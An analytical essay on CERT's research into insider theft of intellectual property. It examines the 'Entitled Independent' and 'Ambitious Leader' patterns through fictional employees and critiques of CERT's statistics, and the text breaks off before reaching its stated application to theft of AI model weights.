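# The lone "entitled" thief and the leader who recruits: two patterns of insider intellectual property theft, and which one theft of AI model weights would follow

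## What insider theft of intellectual property is, and how CERT studied it

In insider theft of intellectual property (IP), someone who has, or used to have, legitimate access to an organization's systems steals its confidential designs, source code, formulas or plans. The thief usually means to take them to a new employer, his own business, or a foreign company or government. Researchers in the CERT program, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, have collected cases of insider crime since 2001, and they sort IP thieves into two patterns. The Entitled Independent acts mainly alone and takes work he feels is his. The Ambitious Leader recruits others to steal for some larger purpose.

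An organization's precautions should depend on whether it expects a lone employee or someone who organizes others. A lone employee may show few warning signs before he copies the files, whereas a leader has to plan, win people over and often gain access to information he has no permission to see.

AI companies now face the same question about two kinds of secret, model weights and know-how. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Know-how is the training methods, code, designs and experience that a developer could use to build a comparable model. CERT drew its two patterns from cases from 2011 and earlier, before today's large models existed, so applying them to weights or know-how means arguing by analogy.

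### What counts, and what CERT files elsewhere

CERT defines insiders as current and former employees, contractors and business partners "who have or had authorized access to their organization's systems, data, and networks", as Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2009) put it in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*. A malicious insider is one who intentionally exceeds or misuses that access in a way that harms the organization's information or systems. Hanley, Dean and colleagues (2011), in *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases*, acknowledge that people disagree about who counts as an insider, for example whether an outsider who breaks into a network becomes one once he has a foothold there. Under CERT's definition he does not, because nobody authorized his access. CERT has since widened its terms to include people who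 do harm by accident, as Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) do in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. The two patterns are based on the older definition of a malicious insider, which requires a deliberate act.

The chapter on IP theft in InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a book by CERT researchers, defines IP as "intangible assets created and owned by an organization" that the organization needs to fulfil its mission. It defines insider theft of IP as "an insider's use of IT to steal proprietary information from the organization", which includes industrial espionage when an insider is involved. In one of the chapter's examples, an engineer and an accomplice stole trade secrets from four high-tech companies they worked for, to use in a company they had set up with money from a foreign country. In another, an employee copied trade secrets worth $40 million to removable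 media and used them in a side business she had started with her husband. Stealing model weights fits this definition easily, but taking know-how fits only in part, because an engineer who leaves with a training method in his memory has not used IT to take it.

CERT separates IP theft from other insider crimes largely by motive. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020) lists the typical motives as revenge for a perceived injustice in sabotage, financial gain in fraud, and business advantage in IP theft. A saboteur uses IT to harm an organization or a person, for instance by deleting data or bringing down systems. A fraudster alters data for personal gain, or steals information such as credit card numbers that makes fraud possible.

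CERT studies these crimes separately mainly because different people commit them. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) compares 80 cases of sabotage, 77 of theft or modification of data for financial gain, and 24 of theft for business advantage. The saboteurs were mostly former employees in highly technical posts, and employers had given most of them system administrator or other privileged access when hiring them. Those who acted for money tended to be clerks and data-entry staff. Half of them were women, and many had accomplices. All 24 who stole for business advantage were men, 71% in technical posts and the rest in sales. The categories overlap. For example, a former vice president of sales copied his employer's customer database, deleted the original and took another job, and CERT counted him under both theft and sabotage.

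National security espionage, also a separate category, means passing information about the national defense to a foreign government or faction, with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. CERT excludes cases involving classified information from its IP theft studies, and *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), a later CERT note on thefts for foreign beneficiaries, also excludes export-controlled information. An engineer who takes his company's unclassified designs to a foreign government has still committed insider IP theft in CERT's sense, although the act may also be economic espionage under American law.

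### How the cases were chosen and read

CERT started its collection with about 150 cases, which it studied jointly with the US Secret Service. By February 2011 the collection held more than 550 cases, 83 of which Hanley and colleagues classed as IP theft. By 2021 Gardner and colleagues reported over 3,000 incidents in which a court had convicted the perpetrator or found him liable. Some files contain investigators' notes and interviews, while others depend on press reports that leave out how the theft took place.

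The two patterns come from a small part of this material. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, worked with 48 cases, up from 35 in the study of 2009. Both times they followed the comparative case study method, in which researchers read a limited number of cases closely and set them against each other, without drawing a random sample. They applied three selection rules:

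- the crime took place in the United States;
- a United States court heard the prosecution;
- enough good information existed to understand the case.

Because of these rules, Moore and colleagues state that their findings cannot be generalized with any confidence to IP theft as a whole. If an employer quietly dismisses a thief, the case never enters the collection. *The prince of insiders* (2024), a study of the personalities of IP thieves and the events that lead up to their thefts, has a similar limitation because it draws its 86 cases from court documents.

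Moore and colleagues write that they found the two patterns "only through extensive group discussion", not through a statistical procedure. The group included people with experience of the behavioral side of insider crime, among them a clinical psychologist, and people who knew the technical side. The two patterns seemed to them to make the best sense of the cases, though they say other ways of dividing the cases are possible. They classed 27 of the 48 cases as Entitled Independent and 21 as Ambitious Leader. Sabotage had been easier to classify because, according to the chapter from InformIT, one distinct pattern fitted almost every case. For IP theft, the researchers could not find a single pattern and settled on two that overlap.

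CERT also broadened its definition of the crime between 2009 and 2011. The 2009 study covered only insiders who used what they took to get a job, help a new employer or promote a business of their own. Moore and colleagues left out anyone who sold the information, reasoning that people who steal mainly for money behave in significantly different ways, and CERT's guide of the same year grouped such sellers with fraudsters. The 2011 definition drops the condition about what the thief did with the information, and sellers make up 10% of that study's 21 Ambitious Leader cases, or two cases. Two cases are too few to have changed the overall results much, but the broader definition matters for AI because it would include an employee who sold model weights to a competitor, whom the 2009 study would have left out.

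### How to read CERT's diagrams

Moore and colleagues present each pattern as a system dynamics model, a diagram of causes and effects in a situation that changes over time. The items in the diagram are quantities that can rise or fall, including some that nobody can measure precisely, such as an insider's sense of loyalty. An arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second. The arrow is solid if the two rise and fall together, and dashed if they move in opposite directions.

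Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a feedback loop. For example, when someone learning the guitar practises more, she plays better, enjoys it more, and so practises even more. Every arrow here is solid, and a small change at any point comes back as a larger one. This is a reinforcing loop, which CERT marks with an R and a number. The same loop can also run downward. If she misses a few weeks, she plays worse, which makes her more likely to miss another.

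Hunger and eating form the other kind of loop. Hunger makes a person eat more (a solid arrow), and eating makes the person less hungry (a dashed arrow). CERT calls this a balancing loop and marks it with a B. Theft can form a balancing loop too, since stealing creates a chance of discovery, and the fear of being caught reduces the thief's desire to steal.

The method suits problems in which well-meant efforts make matters worse, as often happens when employers deal with their staff. Each arrow in the published diagrams records the researchers' judgment that one thing influences another, but not how strongly. Moore and colleagues left further validation for later, possibly by simulation, and expected it to need richer data than they had. The loops are therefore best read as hypotheses about how a theft builds up.

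### Who the thieves were

The profile of the thieves in the 2011 study is more informative when compared with all the insiders in CERT's collection, including saboteurs and fraudsters. The percentages, at least those for sex, job and time of day, leave out cases where that fact is unknown.

| | IP thieves (48 cases) | All insiders in CERT's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 92% | 78% |
| In a technical post | 56% | 48% |
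| Current employee at the time | 75% | 74% |
| Authorized access to the information or systems at the time | almost three-quarters | 31% |
| Acted during working hours | 78% | 26% |
| Used privileged access, such as an administrator's | none | 8% |

IP thieves differ from other insider criminals mainly in their access and timing. The share who are current employees is the same across all insider crimes, and the share in technical jobs differs little. Most IP thieves took information they already had permission to see, and they took it during working hours, when opening those files was part of their job. CERT's researchers conclude that such theft is very hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

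Most of the thieves in the sample were men, but this fact is of doubtful use to employers. The InformIT chapter compares it with American employment figures for 2010 and finds that they don't consistently explain it. Women held about 13% of architectural and engineering jobs but half of sales jobs, and both engineers and salespeople steal IP. CERT advises employers to look at positions and circumstances instead of sex. Hanley and colleagues examined an overlapping set of 50 cases and found that 44% of the thieves were engineers or scientists, 18% managers, 14% salespeople and 10% programmers. The things they took match these jobs. In the 48 cases of the 2011 study, software or source code was stolen in 31%, product information such as designs and formulas in another 31%, business plans in 17%, and customer lists or data in 15%.

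Very few of the thieves CERT studied sold what they took; most wanted an advantage in a new job or business. CERT's researchers had expected to find people stealing for money, and in their book they call that guess "very wrong". The finding deserves some caution, because the 2009 study excluded sellers by definition. The 2011 study is better evidence, because it included sellers and still found only two. About 65% of the thieves in the 2011 study had already accepted a job elsewhere or started a competing company when they stole.

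The last row of the table contradicts the common fear that system administrators, who hold the widest access in most organizations, are the most likely thieves. Cappelli and colleagues found no sign of this in their 24 cases, and the book reports that none of CERT's IP thieves was a system administrator, although a few were other IT staff. Chance alone is unlikely to explain their absence. If privileged access had played a part in IP theft as often as in CERT's cases overall, we would expect about four of the 48 thefts to involve it, and the probability of seeing none would be about one in fifty.

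But that calculation assumes that administrators who steal get caught as often as engineers do. In its book, CERT warns that this may not be true, because the database includes only people who were caught, and administrators may be stealing IP undetected. The sabotage cases illustrate this concern, since most saboteurs had started out with privileged access and most took steps to conceal what they did. Some altered the system logs because they knew investigators would check them, in a few cases to put the blame on someone else.

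## The Entitled Independent: taking work one feels one owns

Moore and colleagues gave the name Entitled Independent to the lone thieves in 27 of their 48 cases. Researchers can usually tell from court files whether a thief acted alone, but they had to infer the explanation that he felt entitled to what he took. They had interviews for only some of the cases.

### How the feeling builds up

An invented programmer, Martin, illustrates the pattern from start to finish. He joins a company that sells scheduling software to hospitals, and he wants to contribute, which is where CERT's diagram begins. He puts in time and writes code that the whole team relies on. His colleagues do much the same and think no more about it, but Martin is predisposed to feel entitled, so each contribution strengthens his sense that he has a claim on whatever the team produces. He then invests more of himself in the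 team, which makes the claim seem stronger still. This is the reinforcing loop R1.

Loop R2 concerns a particular product. Martin spends two years on the part of the program that assigns nurses to shifts, and he comes to think of it as his scheduler. This sense of ownership adds to his wider feeling of entitlement, which keeps him working on the scheduler. Moore and colleagues think the loop is strongest in people who see their role as especially important. The product needn't be software. A salesman may feel the same way about a list of customer contacts he has spent years building.

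Good management can strengthen both loops. One of the researchers met a man whose employer had told him that his efforts had saved the company "millions of dollars", and the compliment unintentionally fed his sense of entitlement. Moore and colleagues describe him only as someone at significant risk of insider crime and don't report that he stole anything. His case illustrates how praise might affect a person like Martin, but it isn't evidence that praise leads to theft.

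### From a refused request to a job offer

Martin asks for a raise and the company turns him down. In the real cases, employees had typically asked for better pay or benefits, a promotion or a relocation, and some were unhappy about the threat of layoffs. The refusal makes Martin dissatisfied. He cares less about contributing, his loyalty weakens, and he starts to look for another job. When a competitor offers him one, he begins to plan the move. He could use the scheduler to impress his next employer, or at least to save himself months of work. This makes him want to take it more, as do his resentment and his feeling that it belongs to him.

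Read literally, the diagram conflicts with the pattern here. Martin's desire to contribute drives R1 and R2, so if the refusal lowers that desire, both loops should start to run downward, and his sense of entitlement should fade along with his effort. Yet the pattern requires him to stop caring about the company while still regarding the scheduler as his own. The natural fix is to treat entitlement as something that accumulates, so that Martin stops adding to it but keeps what he has built up. Moore and colleagues don't make this distinction, though their account seems to need it.

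Dissatisfaction showed in only nine of the 27 Entitled Independent cases (33%), though some of the other 18 men may have felt resentment that left no trace. CERT's summary of the pattern, in which a disappointing event sets off the search for a new job, therefore has direct support in only a third of the cases. For the rest, an attractive offer may have been enough.

The thieves' plans were often vague. A third of them used the information to get a new job or to benefit a new employer, while 37% took it just in case they needed it. In the 2009 study, Moore and colleagues put this second figure at 44%, but they also wrote that 80% of the lone thieves had no specific plans for the information, without reconciling the two numbers. Apparently it was hard to tell from the files what these men intended. If Martin belongs to the 37%, he copies the scheduler without having decided what to do with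 it, and perhaps never opens it again.

### Fear of being caught

The company may notice if Martin copies anything, which gives him a reason to hesitate. This is the balancing loop B1, the only one of the four loops that works against the theft. CERT's cases can't show how strong it is, because people who are deterred from stealing are never prosecuted for it.

Deception weakens B1 through the reinforcing loop R3. Suppose Martin's manager asks what he will do next, and he answers that he is taking a few months off. The lie makes him feel safer, so he goes back for the test data and the design documents, which gives him more to conceal. A real thief in the study told his manager when he resigned that he had no job lined up, although he had already told a coworker about his new job at a competitor. Such a lie is risky because the manager and the coworker may talk to each other.

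But only six of these 27 men (22%) used explicit deception, and Moore and colleagues report that the group as a whole showed little concern about being caught. They trace this to the same predisposition that produces the entitlement, because such people tend to overrate their own abilities and underrate other people's. They also suggest that the sense of entitlement must have been particularly strong, since someone who believes the files are his sees no reason to hide taking them.

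A simpler explanation for the low rate of deception is that the thieves had no need to lie. In the 2009 study, 67% of the lone thieves had authorization for everything they took. A programmer who opens the same source code every day can copy it without anyone questioning him, whatever he believes about who owns it. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of entitlement. The true rate may also be higher, if the more careful liars escaped prosecution.

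Martin copies the scheduler nine days before he hands in his notice. Like him, 52% of the Entitled Independents stole within a month of resigning. About a third had been planning for more than a month before they left, and 19% had started stealing that early. This timing fits the idea that the prospect of leaving, more than any long-held scheme, leads people who vaguely feel they own their work to steal it.

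### What the 60% figure counts

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that how entitled the thieves felt is hard to quantify without interviewing them as a group. Their evidence for entitlement comes partly from interviews in a number of cases, which the 2009 study had described more modestly as "feedback from a small sample of subjects". Their only other evidence is that 60 percent of the Entitled Independents stole information they had at least partly developed or for which they had signed an IP agreement, the contract in which an employee accepts that the employer owns what he produces.

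I think this statistic can't support what CERT concludes from it, because the two alternatives joined by "or" are evidence for opposite conclusions.

Someone who helped write a program has some reason to feel that it is theirs, but if they signed an IP agreement, they accepted that it is not.

CERT seems to reason that someone who signs such an agreement and takes the work anyway must feel a strong claim to it. That may be true of someone who signed on his first day and never thought about it again, but the 60% would also include someone who knew the code belonged to the company and took it anyway. Moore and colleagues hypothesize from their own cases that IP thieves are more likely to deceive their employer if they have signed an IP agreement. This favors the second explanation, since people rarely lie to cover up taking something they consider theirs.

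The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of the numbers behind the statistic. Of the 27 men, 37% had helped to develop what they took, which makes ten. Another 41%, or eleven, had signed an agreement, and 60% is about sixteen. Ten and eleven make twenty-one, so about five men must appear in both groups:

| | Signed an IP agreement | No agreement on record |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop what he took | about 5 | about 5 |
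| No part in developing it on record | about 6 | about 11 |

So about six men count as entitled only because they had signed away any claim to the material. Without them, the figure falls from 60% to 37%. CERT's summary still states that "well over half" of the thieves appeared to feel entitled because they had directly helped develop the information, despite signing an agreement. Only the five men in the top left cell, fewer than one in five, fit that description completely.

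The statistic has also changed as the collection grew. In 2009, Moore and colleagues reported that nearly 75% of the lone thieves met the same either-or condition and that about half had helped develop what they took. Both shares were lower two years later. The groups are so small that a few new cases can change a percentage considerably, so all of these figures are best treated as approximate.

As further support, CERT reports that 74% of the Entitled Independents stole within their own area of responsibility. We would expect this of any thief who takes what he has access to, since most employees can open little beyond the files they work on. To show that a sense of ownership matters, researchers would have to compare employees who had built a product with colleagues who had the same access but had not built it, and see which group took copies more often. They can't make that comparison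 with CERT's sample because it includes only thieves.

### Four states of mind behind the same copied files

"Entitled" covers several states of mind, which is part of the difficulty. Martin could leave with the same files on the same USB drive for any of the reasons below, and the company's logs would look identical.

| | What Martin thinks | Nearest figure for CERT's 27 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of ownership | This is my scheduler. | 10 had helped to develop what they took |
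| Claim of right | I'm allowed to take it, whatever the contract states. | none |
| Grievance | They refused me the raise, so they owe me this. | 9 showed dissatisfaction |
| Habit | I always keep copies of my work. | 10 took the material just in case |

A person can feel that something is his without believing he is entitled to take it. A tenant may speak of "my flat" and feel attached to it without thinking he may sell it. Martin can likewise think of the scheduler as his and still know that taking it would be wrong. A person can also hold a grievance against his employer without feeling attached to what he steals.

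The cases that Moore and colleagues use to illustrate entitlement fall in different rows of the table. One man, after being dismissed, broke into his former employer's office to find out whether the company had made any progress on the product he had helped to develop. He seems to have been motivated almost entirely by a feeling of ownership, though breaking in suggests he knew he no longer had any right to be there. Another man, whose employer had refused him a raise, stole the client database and, as he left, threatened to put the company out of business. CERT presents him as an extreme case of entitlement, but the threat is better evidence of a grievance than of entitlement, and it resembles the revenge that CERT elsewhere associates with sabotage.

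In the most puzzling example, a man stole his employer's critical software and marketed a copy. He then wrote a long manuscript claiming that he was innocent and that everyone at the trial had lied. He may have sincerely believed that the software was his to sell, but someone who believed that could have admitted the facts and disputed the law instead of accusing the witnesses of lying. The manuscript is at least as consistent with a convicted man's ordinary refusal to admit what he did.

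### What research on psychological ownership supports

Organizational researchers have studied the first row of the table as psychological ownership. *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, an early statement of the theory by Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, defines it as the state in which a person feels that something, or a piece of it, is "theirs". People can feel this way about things they don't legally own and things that aren't physical. The paper cites observations of small children who believed that a nursery rhyme belonged to whoever had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without permission. Adults quarrel similarly over who first had an idea.

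Pierce and colleagues propose that people feel this way at work because possessions meet certain needs, including the needs for an identity and for a place of one's own. An employee may come to experience his ideas and the results of his work as part of himself. So the theory gives reasonable support to the early part of CERT's model. Martin could quite plausibly come to feel that the scheduler is his, even without an unusual personality.

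This research offers much less support for the step from ownership to theft. Pierce and colleagues expect feelings of ownership to have both good and bad effects. An employee who feels ownership may make sacrifices and take on responsibility, or he may keep ideas and information from his colleagues. They note that their field had not yet verified such claims empirically. *Psychological Ownership and Knowledge Behaviors During a Pandemic*, a later study of 217 people in knowledge-intensive organizations, also examines how the feeling relates to both sharing and hiding knowledge. Hiding knowledge from colleagues is a different act from taking it out of the company, and a man who is deeply attached to his scheduler might well decide to stay with it.

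*Employee Guarding*, a paper on possessiveness toward employees, observes that nearly all empirical work on psychological ownership concerns people's feelings toward a job or an organization. Few of these studies measure how people feel about a particular file or design.

Research on trade secrets gives more direct evidence. *The Behavioral Foundations of Trade Secrets* (Feldman, 2006) surveyed 260 high-tech employees in Silicon Valley about a departing employee who holds confidential information. It varied whether the departing employee had downloaded the information and whether he had developed it himself. Downloading affected almost everything the survey measured, including the respondents' own intention to share the information. *Psychological Aspects of Trade Secrets* (Feldman, 2005) reported that on most measures downloading mattered significantly more to employees than who had created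 the knowledge, though authorship did affect how much moral guilt they attached to taking it.

These results suggest that entitlement plays a smaller role than CERT gives it. Having written the scheduler may not give Martin much of a motive to take it, but it may remove some of the guilt that would otherwise stop him. His motive would then have to come from something else, such as the new job. This interpretation is tentative because Feldman's sample was not random, and answering questions about a hypothetical employee is easier than deciding what to do with one's own files.

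Another study, *Invention Withholding in Commercial Organizations* (Erez, Shani and Carmeli, 2025), asked employees whether they had deliberately concealed an invention from their company, as distinct from failing to report one because, for example, they were busy or thought it wasn't ready. According to Tel Aviv University's summary, *Why Do Employees Keep Their Ideas from Their Bosses?*, 54 of 199 inventors (27%) admitted in an anonymous questionnaire that they had withheld at least one invention. Of those 54, 28% (about fifteen people, or 8% of all respondents) said outright that they meant to develop it after leaving or bring it to their next employer.

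Some of the other inventors said they felt the invention was their personal creation. Others said they were in conflict with their employer, distrusted management, were unhappy with their pay, or feared someone else would take the credit. Ownership and grievance appear here as separate reasons for the same behavior, much as they do in the table above, and neither requires the other. The comparison with CERT's thieves isn't exact, because these inventors withheld something the company had never seen, while Martin copies something it already has. But the questionnaire reached people whose cases had never gone to court, which CERT's method can't do.

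### Grievance and habit

Writers on insider theft often merge entitlement with grievance. Shaw and Stock (2011), for example, use the label "Entitled Disgruntled Thief" in *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*. The label fits the man with the client database, but it leaves out the 18 Entitled Independents who showed no dissatisfaction. They were two-thirds of the group, and an employer who watched only for unhappy staff would miss them.

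*The prince of insiders* goes further, describing IP thieves as charming and manipulative instead of disgruntled. The researchers had a language model, ChatGPT-4, read quotations from 29 of their 86 thieves and score each man for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate and deceive others. The average score was about 0.7 standard deviations above the general population's. If these scores are right, they are a problem for CERT's account, because a calculating deceiver does not innocently believe that the files are his.

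The evidence for this portrait is thin, though. Court documents tend to quote a defendant's most incriminating words, which would make almost anyone sound manipulative. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't examine stress in the thieves' lives or organizations, so they could easily have missed a grievance. And their 86 cases include thieves who worked with others, whom CERT would not have classed as Entitled Independents.

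Habit gets the least attention of the four, although it may explain many cases. *Recent Study Reveals Troubling Amount of Employee Misuse and Theft*, an article by the employment law firm Littler, describes a Ponemon Institute survey of 3,317 people in six industrialized countries. More than half admitted to sending business documents to their personal email accounts, and 41% did so at least once a week. Most didn't think this was wrong, and their most common excuse was that it did the company no harm, which is not a claim to own the documents.

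Firstpost's *Employees Steal Corporate Data And Don't Believe It's Wrong* reports on a Symantec survey that may well be the same one. Half of the respondents who had left or lost a job in the previous year had kept confidential data, and 40% planned to use such data in a new job. Symantec sells security software meant to prevent this sort of loss, so it had a commercial interest in alarming figures. "Confidential data" can also mean anything from a source code repository to an old slide deck.

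Even if the true share of departing employees who take confidential files is only a fraction of what Symantec found, it is a problem for R1. Moore and colleagues suppose that the thief is more predisposed to feel entitled than his coworkers. If a substantial minority of departing employees take files, this predisposition is either fairly common or unnecessary. The 27 men in CERT's sample might then stand out because of the value of what they took, or because somebody noticed and a prosecutor thought the case worth bringing.

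## The Ambitious Leader: recruiting others to take it

Martin can take the scheduler without help because he works on it every day. His manager, Daniel, who is also fictional, plans to leave and start a rival company that sells to the same hospitals. For that he needs the whole program, the hospitals' contracts with their prices and renewal dates, and the notes on how each hospital has set up its system. He can open the source code, but only the sales department can open the contracts and only the support staff can open the notes. To get everything, he must either bring other people into the plan or find a reason to ask for wider access.

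Moore and colleagues put 21 of their 48 cases in the pattern CERT calls the Ambitious Leader, and divide them by aim. In eleven (52%), the insider had specific plans to develop a competing product or draw clients away from his employer. In eight (38%), he was working with a competitor to help his new employer. The other two (10%) are the sellers. Daniel belongs to the first group, as would anyone who leaves to set up a competitor with his old employer's designs.

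### The leader and the insider may be different people

The leader may be an outsider who talks an employee into stealing. CERT also includes in this pattern thieves who want to help a foreign country they feel attached to, and treats the attachment as a kind of implicit recruitment.

Recruitment by outsiders is fairly common across all insider crime. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers roughly 1,100 insiders from CERT's larger collection, including fraudsters and saboteurs. Outsiders recruited or induced 157 of them (14%), but competitors won over only 29 of the insiders. Another 128 worked with at least one other insider. More than half had no accomplice.

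"Ambitious Leader" is therefore the name of a class of cases, and in some of them the employee who took the files was neither ambitious nor a leader. Most of CERT's figures describe "the insider", so the figure for deception, for example, may include a leader's lies in some cases and a recruit's in others.

The table gives the main figures, with case counts calculated from the percentages. The right-hand column comes from the 2009 study, which based the pattern on about half of 35 cases.

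| | 2011 study (21 cases) | 2009 study |
|---|---|---|
| Showed dissatisfaction | 10% (2) | 6% |
| Stole within own area of responsibility | 86% (18) | almost all |
| Helped to develop what was stolen | 62% (13) | over half |
| Lead insider had permission for only part of the target | 52% (11) | 55% or 69% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 71% (15) | 84% |
| Created a new business | 43% (9) | 37% |
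| Coordinated with a competitor | 43% (9) | 37% |
| Collected information in advance | 38% (8) | 60% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 43% (9) | 43% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 62% (13) | 67% |
| Used explicit deception | 43% (9) | 34% |
| Had an IP agreement | 48% (10) | 46% |

As with the lone thieves, some of these figures changed a lot in two years. The share who planned more than a month ahead fell by 13 percentage points, and the share who collected information in advance fell by 22. The two rows on the timing of the theft total more than 100%, so at least one insider began early and was still taking files in his last weeks.

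### A promise in place of a grievance

According to Moore and colleagues, these insiders start out much as the lone thieves do. The main difference is that hardly any of them seemed unhappy at work. A leader's promise of something better motivated them to steal, as a refused raise does in the other pattern.

In CERT's best illustration, the head of the public finance department at a securities firm organized his employees to collect documents for a competitor. Over a single weekend he sent the head of sales resignation letters for himself and each of his recruits, and the following week the whole group started work at the competitor. CERT gives no indication that the firm had treated any of them badly, and they followed their manager to what were presumably better jobs.

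But the 10% figure is weak evidence that these thieves were content. Court files are meant to establish what someone did, and may contain little about his mood. Of the roughly 1,100 insiders in the Software Engineering Institute's slides, only 51 (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, and two-thirds of those were saboteurs, so 10% isn't low by comparison. If CERT's researchers applied similar standards in both counts, the unusual figure is the 33% for the lone thieves.

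Low dissatisfaction fits the charming, manipulative thief described in *The prince of insiders*, though that description is based on quotations from only 29 of its 86 cases. Charm and manipulation would be more useful to someone who has to win over colleagues than to a programmer copying his own code. The study counts recruiting a co-offender, or trying to, among the behaviors that lead up to a theft, but it doesn't report whether the recruiters were the ones who scored high for manipulation.

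### Why a thief needs other people

Companies restrict access so that, for example, a programmer can't steal the sales contracts, and neither can an intruder who gets his password. CERT's central claim about the Ambitious Leader is that these restrictions also affect how a determined thief operates, because the less any one participant can access, the more people, planning and coordination the theft requires.

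Daniel, for example, might list what the new company needs and find that he can open only the source code. If he asked for access to the contracts, he would have to explain why a development manager wants to read them. So he approaches Anna, who handles renewals in the sales department, and offers her a senior post in the new business. Anna can reach the contracts but not the support notes, so they recruit a third person who can. The three then have to agree on who copies what, where they keep the copies and when each of them resigns. Daniel has solved his access problem, but two other people now know what he is doing.

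In 52% of the cases, the lead insider had permission for only part of what he wanted and had to take steps to get the rest. This figure is uncertain, because the 2009 study gave it as 55% in one passage and 69% in another without explaining the difference. By any of these figures, many lead insiders already had access to everything they wanted, so divided access can't explain why they involved anyone else.

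Moore and colleagues call recruitment "the primary means" by which leaders gain more access, though two years earlier they had called it only "a primary means". Neither study reports how many leaders recruited others to gain access, and it is uncertain how many of the 21 cases involved a recruited colleague.

In the case they use to illustrate wider access, the insider went to her supervisor rather than recruiting a colleague. She was passing proprietary documents to a foreign company, and she asked to be assigned to a special project that would let her see highly sensitive information. A few weeks later she left the country with a company laptop and many paper and electronic documents. Asking has an advantage over recruiting, since a supervisor who approves the request doesn't know that he is helping a thief. Asking also leaves a record, and a request for sensitive work from someone about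 to leave may look like enthusiasm at the time but looks odd in hindsight.

An example from InformIT fits the theory better. A contractor worked with a former employee of the same organization to steal information for a competing business. Former employees usually can't open the company's files, so they need someone who is still inside. The organization noticed that the contractor was emailing IP from his work account to a personal one, and investigated. A court later sentenced him to 26 years in prison and fined him $850,000.

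The securities firm fits less well. A department head can probably open most of his own department's documents, so he may not have needed his staff to get them. He more likely wanted the staff themselves. A competitor that hires a public finance team gets people who know the clients and can start work right away, and the documents make them more useful. Daniel might want Anna for the same reason, because hospital managers know her and take her calls.

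Leaders may therefore recruit for two reasons, to reach files and to staff a business, and the court records would look much the same either way. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to compare how often leaders recruited a colleague when they could open all the files themselves and when they couldn't. Moore and colleagues present the link between recruitment and lack of access as a hypothesis, which seems appropriate.

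### Planning that others can notice

The balancing loop B1, the lone thief's fear of being caught, starts with the theft. In the Ambitious Leader's diagram, CERT adds a second balancing loop, B2, which works the same way but starts earlier, with the planning. The more the leader wants the information, the more he plans. People may notice the planning, so he worries about being caught, and the worry weakens his wish to continue.

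Daniel becomes exposed to B2 months before he takes any files. He registers a company, looks at offices and has long lunches with Anna, whose work has little to do with his. A hospital manager mentions to someone in sales that Daniel has been asking when the contract runs out. Martin, by contrast, had almost nothing to hide until he copied the scheduler, nine days before he resigned.

In the longest-running example, an insider planned with a competing organization abroad and sent it documents for almost two years before she resigned. She seems to be the same woman who asked for the special project. If so, her case is a reason not to expect too much of B2, because two years of planning and copying apparently did not scare her off.

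As with B1, prosecuted cases can't show how often B2 stops a theft.

Two of the three forms of planning that CERT counts, creating a business and coordinating with a competitor, are things that honest employees also do before they leave. A coworker who hears that Daniel is renting an office can infer that he may resign, but not that he means to take the contracts. Only the third form, collecting information in advance, points fairly directly to theft, and only eight of the 21 insiders did it. B2 may therefore do more to frighten a leader than to alert his employer.

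### Signed agreements and lies

A leader with plans to protect has more reason to lie than Martin did, and nine of the 21 insiders (43%) used deception to hide their plans. Moore and colleagues conclude that loop R3, in which lies make a thief feel safer and so bolder, is twice as strong here as among the lone thieves. They seem to base this on the share of insiders who lied, which is about double the share among lone thieves. But that share doesn't measure how much a lie emboldens the person who tells it, which is what R3 describes. The same lie could embolden Daniel and Martin equally, even if Daniel is twice as likely to tell it.

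In ten of CERT's 21 cases, the insider had an IP agreement with his employer. All but "a few" of those ten insiders used deception, and they made up most of the insiders who did. Moore and colleagues hypothesized from this that a signed agreement is associated with more deception.

Their explanation is that the agreement shows an employee that his employer cares about theft, so if he decides to steal anyway, he expects someone to be watching and takes more trouble to hide it. They suggest that an employer who publicized its concern and pursued violations may have had the same effect. That would be awkward for a company that wants honest employees, but Moore and colleagues see an advantage, because a lie gives the employer one more thing to check.

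The strength of the evidence depends on what "a few" means. If it means three, seven of the ten insiders with agreements lied, compared with two of the eleven without. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in forty. If it means four, the figures are six of ten and three of eleven, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Support for the hypothesis therefore depends on a single case. In 2009, Moore and colleagues counted only one insider with an agreement who didn't lie, so the exceptions have become more common as the collection has grown.

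The lone thieves offer little support for a link between signing an agreement and lying. Eleven of them had signed agreements and only six lied, so at least five signed and stole without lying about it. An agreement may matter more to someone with a plan and accomplices to protect.

Besides awareness, another possible explanation is that an agreement gives the company a reason to ask departing employees whether they have returned everything. One insider had signed an agreement that required him to return all proprietary information and software when he left. When the company asked whether he had, he could only confess or lie. He lied, and later built a rival product from the stolen software and marketed it abroad. A thief at a company without agreements might take the same software and never be asked. If this explanation is right, agreements change what employers ask and may have no effect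 on how secretive thieves are.

The way cases reach court could also produce the pattern. A prosecutor who wants to show that a thief knew he was doing wrong will look for both a signed contract and a lie, so the case file is likely to mention both. When the evidence of ownership is already clear, nobody may bother to record what the thief told his manager on his last day.

### Why people don't back out

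Planning has a second effect, which works against B2. By the spring Daniel has given up his weekends for half a year and put his savings into the new company. If he starts to have doubts, he may continue because he has already put in so much. Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect, in which people often keep going with something because of time or money they can't get back, even when their original reasons no longer hold.

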